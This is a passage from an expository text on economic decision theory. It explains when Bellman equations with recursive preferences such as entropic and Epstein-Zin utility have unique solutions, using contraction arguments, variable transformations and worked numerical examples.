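The certainty equivalent can also depend on memory. In one of Haskell's examples, a person is averse to risk when their wealth is above a target and seeks risk when it is below. With an entropic parameter of −0.2 above the target and 0.2 below it, the toss between 0 and 10 is worth 2.83 to the person when they are above the target and 7.17 when they are below. In another example, a single number is both the probability that an anxious person assigns to disaster and a direct reduction in their wellbeing. An observer may then be unable to tell whether the person acts from pessimism or to avoid distress.

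Haskell's minimal state can still be larger than an agent needs to make decisions. If the habit formula were c − z instead of √(c − z), a higher stock would lower the value of every plan by the same amount and never change a choice. But the state would have to record the stock, because the person would rather continue from a low stock than from a high one. The minimal state therefore preserves comparisons between histories, even those nobody has to act on, as well as choices after each history.

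For the Bellman equation to work on this state, the available choices must also depend only on information in the state. If a person's budget depends on wealth, the state must include wealth even if it has no effect on their preferences. Haskell's model is narrower than a general MDP in that consumption doesn't affect the probabilities of the next physical state.

### When the equation has a solution

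Haskell's problems end after finitely many periods, so backward induction computes the values one date at a time. If W and M are continuous, and the sets of available choices are closed and bounded and vary continuously with the state, some choice attains each maximum. Making these choices gives a policy that is optimal even among policies that can depend on the full history.

Backward induction cannot start without a last date. The standard alternative is to guess the values, put them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeat with the result. When V = R + γM and M[k + V] = k + M[V], this converges for bounded rewards and a discount below 1. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their certainty equivalents also differ by at most d, because adding d to either guess makes it at least as high as the other and raises its certainty equivalent by d. After one update,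 the guesses differ by at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to a single bounded solution from any starting guess. The updates in the entropic and worst-case recursions are both contractions.

Epstein-Zin recursions generally lack it, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the EIS is ½, the discount is 0.9 and consumption is always 10. The equation is then

V = 1/(0.01 + 0.9/V′)

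The correct value is 10, but zero is also a solution if we extend the formula to V′ = 0 by continuity. An update leaves a guess of 0 unchanged and raises a guess of 0.1 to about 0.111, so the gap between them grows. Repeated updates lead to 10 from any positive guess, but stay at zero if they start there.

Substituting x = 1/V removes the unwanted solution V = 0, which corresponds to an infinite x. The equation becomes x = 0.01 + 0.9x′, a contraction whose only finite solution is x = 0.1.

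The same approach works for the Epstein-Zin person who preferred plan A. With r = 0, this person's x for the toss between 0 and 10 is 2.25. If we add 1 to both continuations, x rises by about 1.94, so the update can nearly double the distance between two guesses. If we instead write the recursion in terms of y = √x, it becomes y = √(r + 0.9(E[y′])²). When the average of y′ changes, y changes by at most √0.9 (about 0.95) times as much, so the updates converge.

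Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2024), in *Stochastic dynamic programming under recursive Epstein-Zin preferences*, use transformations to prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution for a broad class of MDPs. Guanlong Ren and John Stachurski had earlier applied Du's theorem on increasing convex or concave operators to three cases in which RRA exceeds 1/EIS: both below 1, both above 1, and 1/EIS below 1 with RRA above 1. Such methods guarantee a unique solution only away from the edge of the permitted range, or under an extra condition that rules out solutions such as the zero in the example.

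Jaśkiewicz and Nowak replace Du's theorem with a contraction argument in the first two of these cases, so they don't need conditions at the edge. They also allow payoffs without an upper bound by measuring the distance between guesses relative to a function that may grow with the state. In two examples with bounded rewards, their method guarantees a faster rate of convergence. It also covers some parameters for which Du's theorem doesn't apply because the update is neither convex nor concave. They first analyze agents that use the same rule in every period, then extend the analysis to policies that depend on history.

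The long-run risk model, with an RRA of 7.5 or 10 and an EIS of 1.5, falls under the remaining case, where 1/EIS is below 1 and RRA is above 1. Economists who use those parameters in an MDP therefore can't rely on the contraction argument for the other two cases, and have to check the conditions of a theorem such as the one Ren and Stachurski used.
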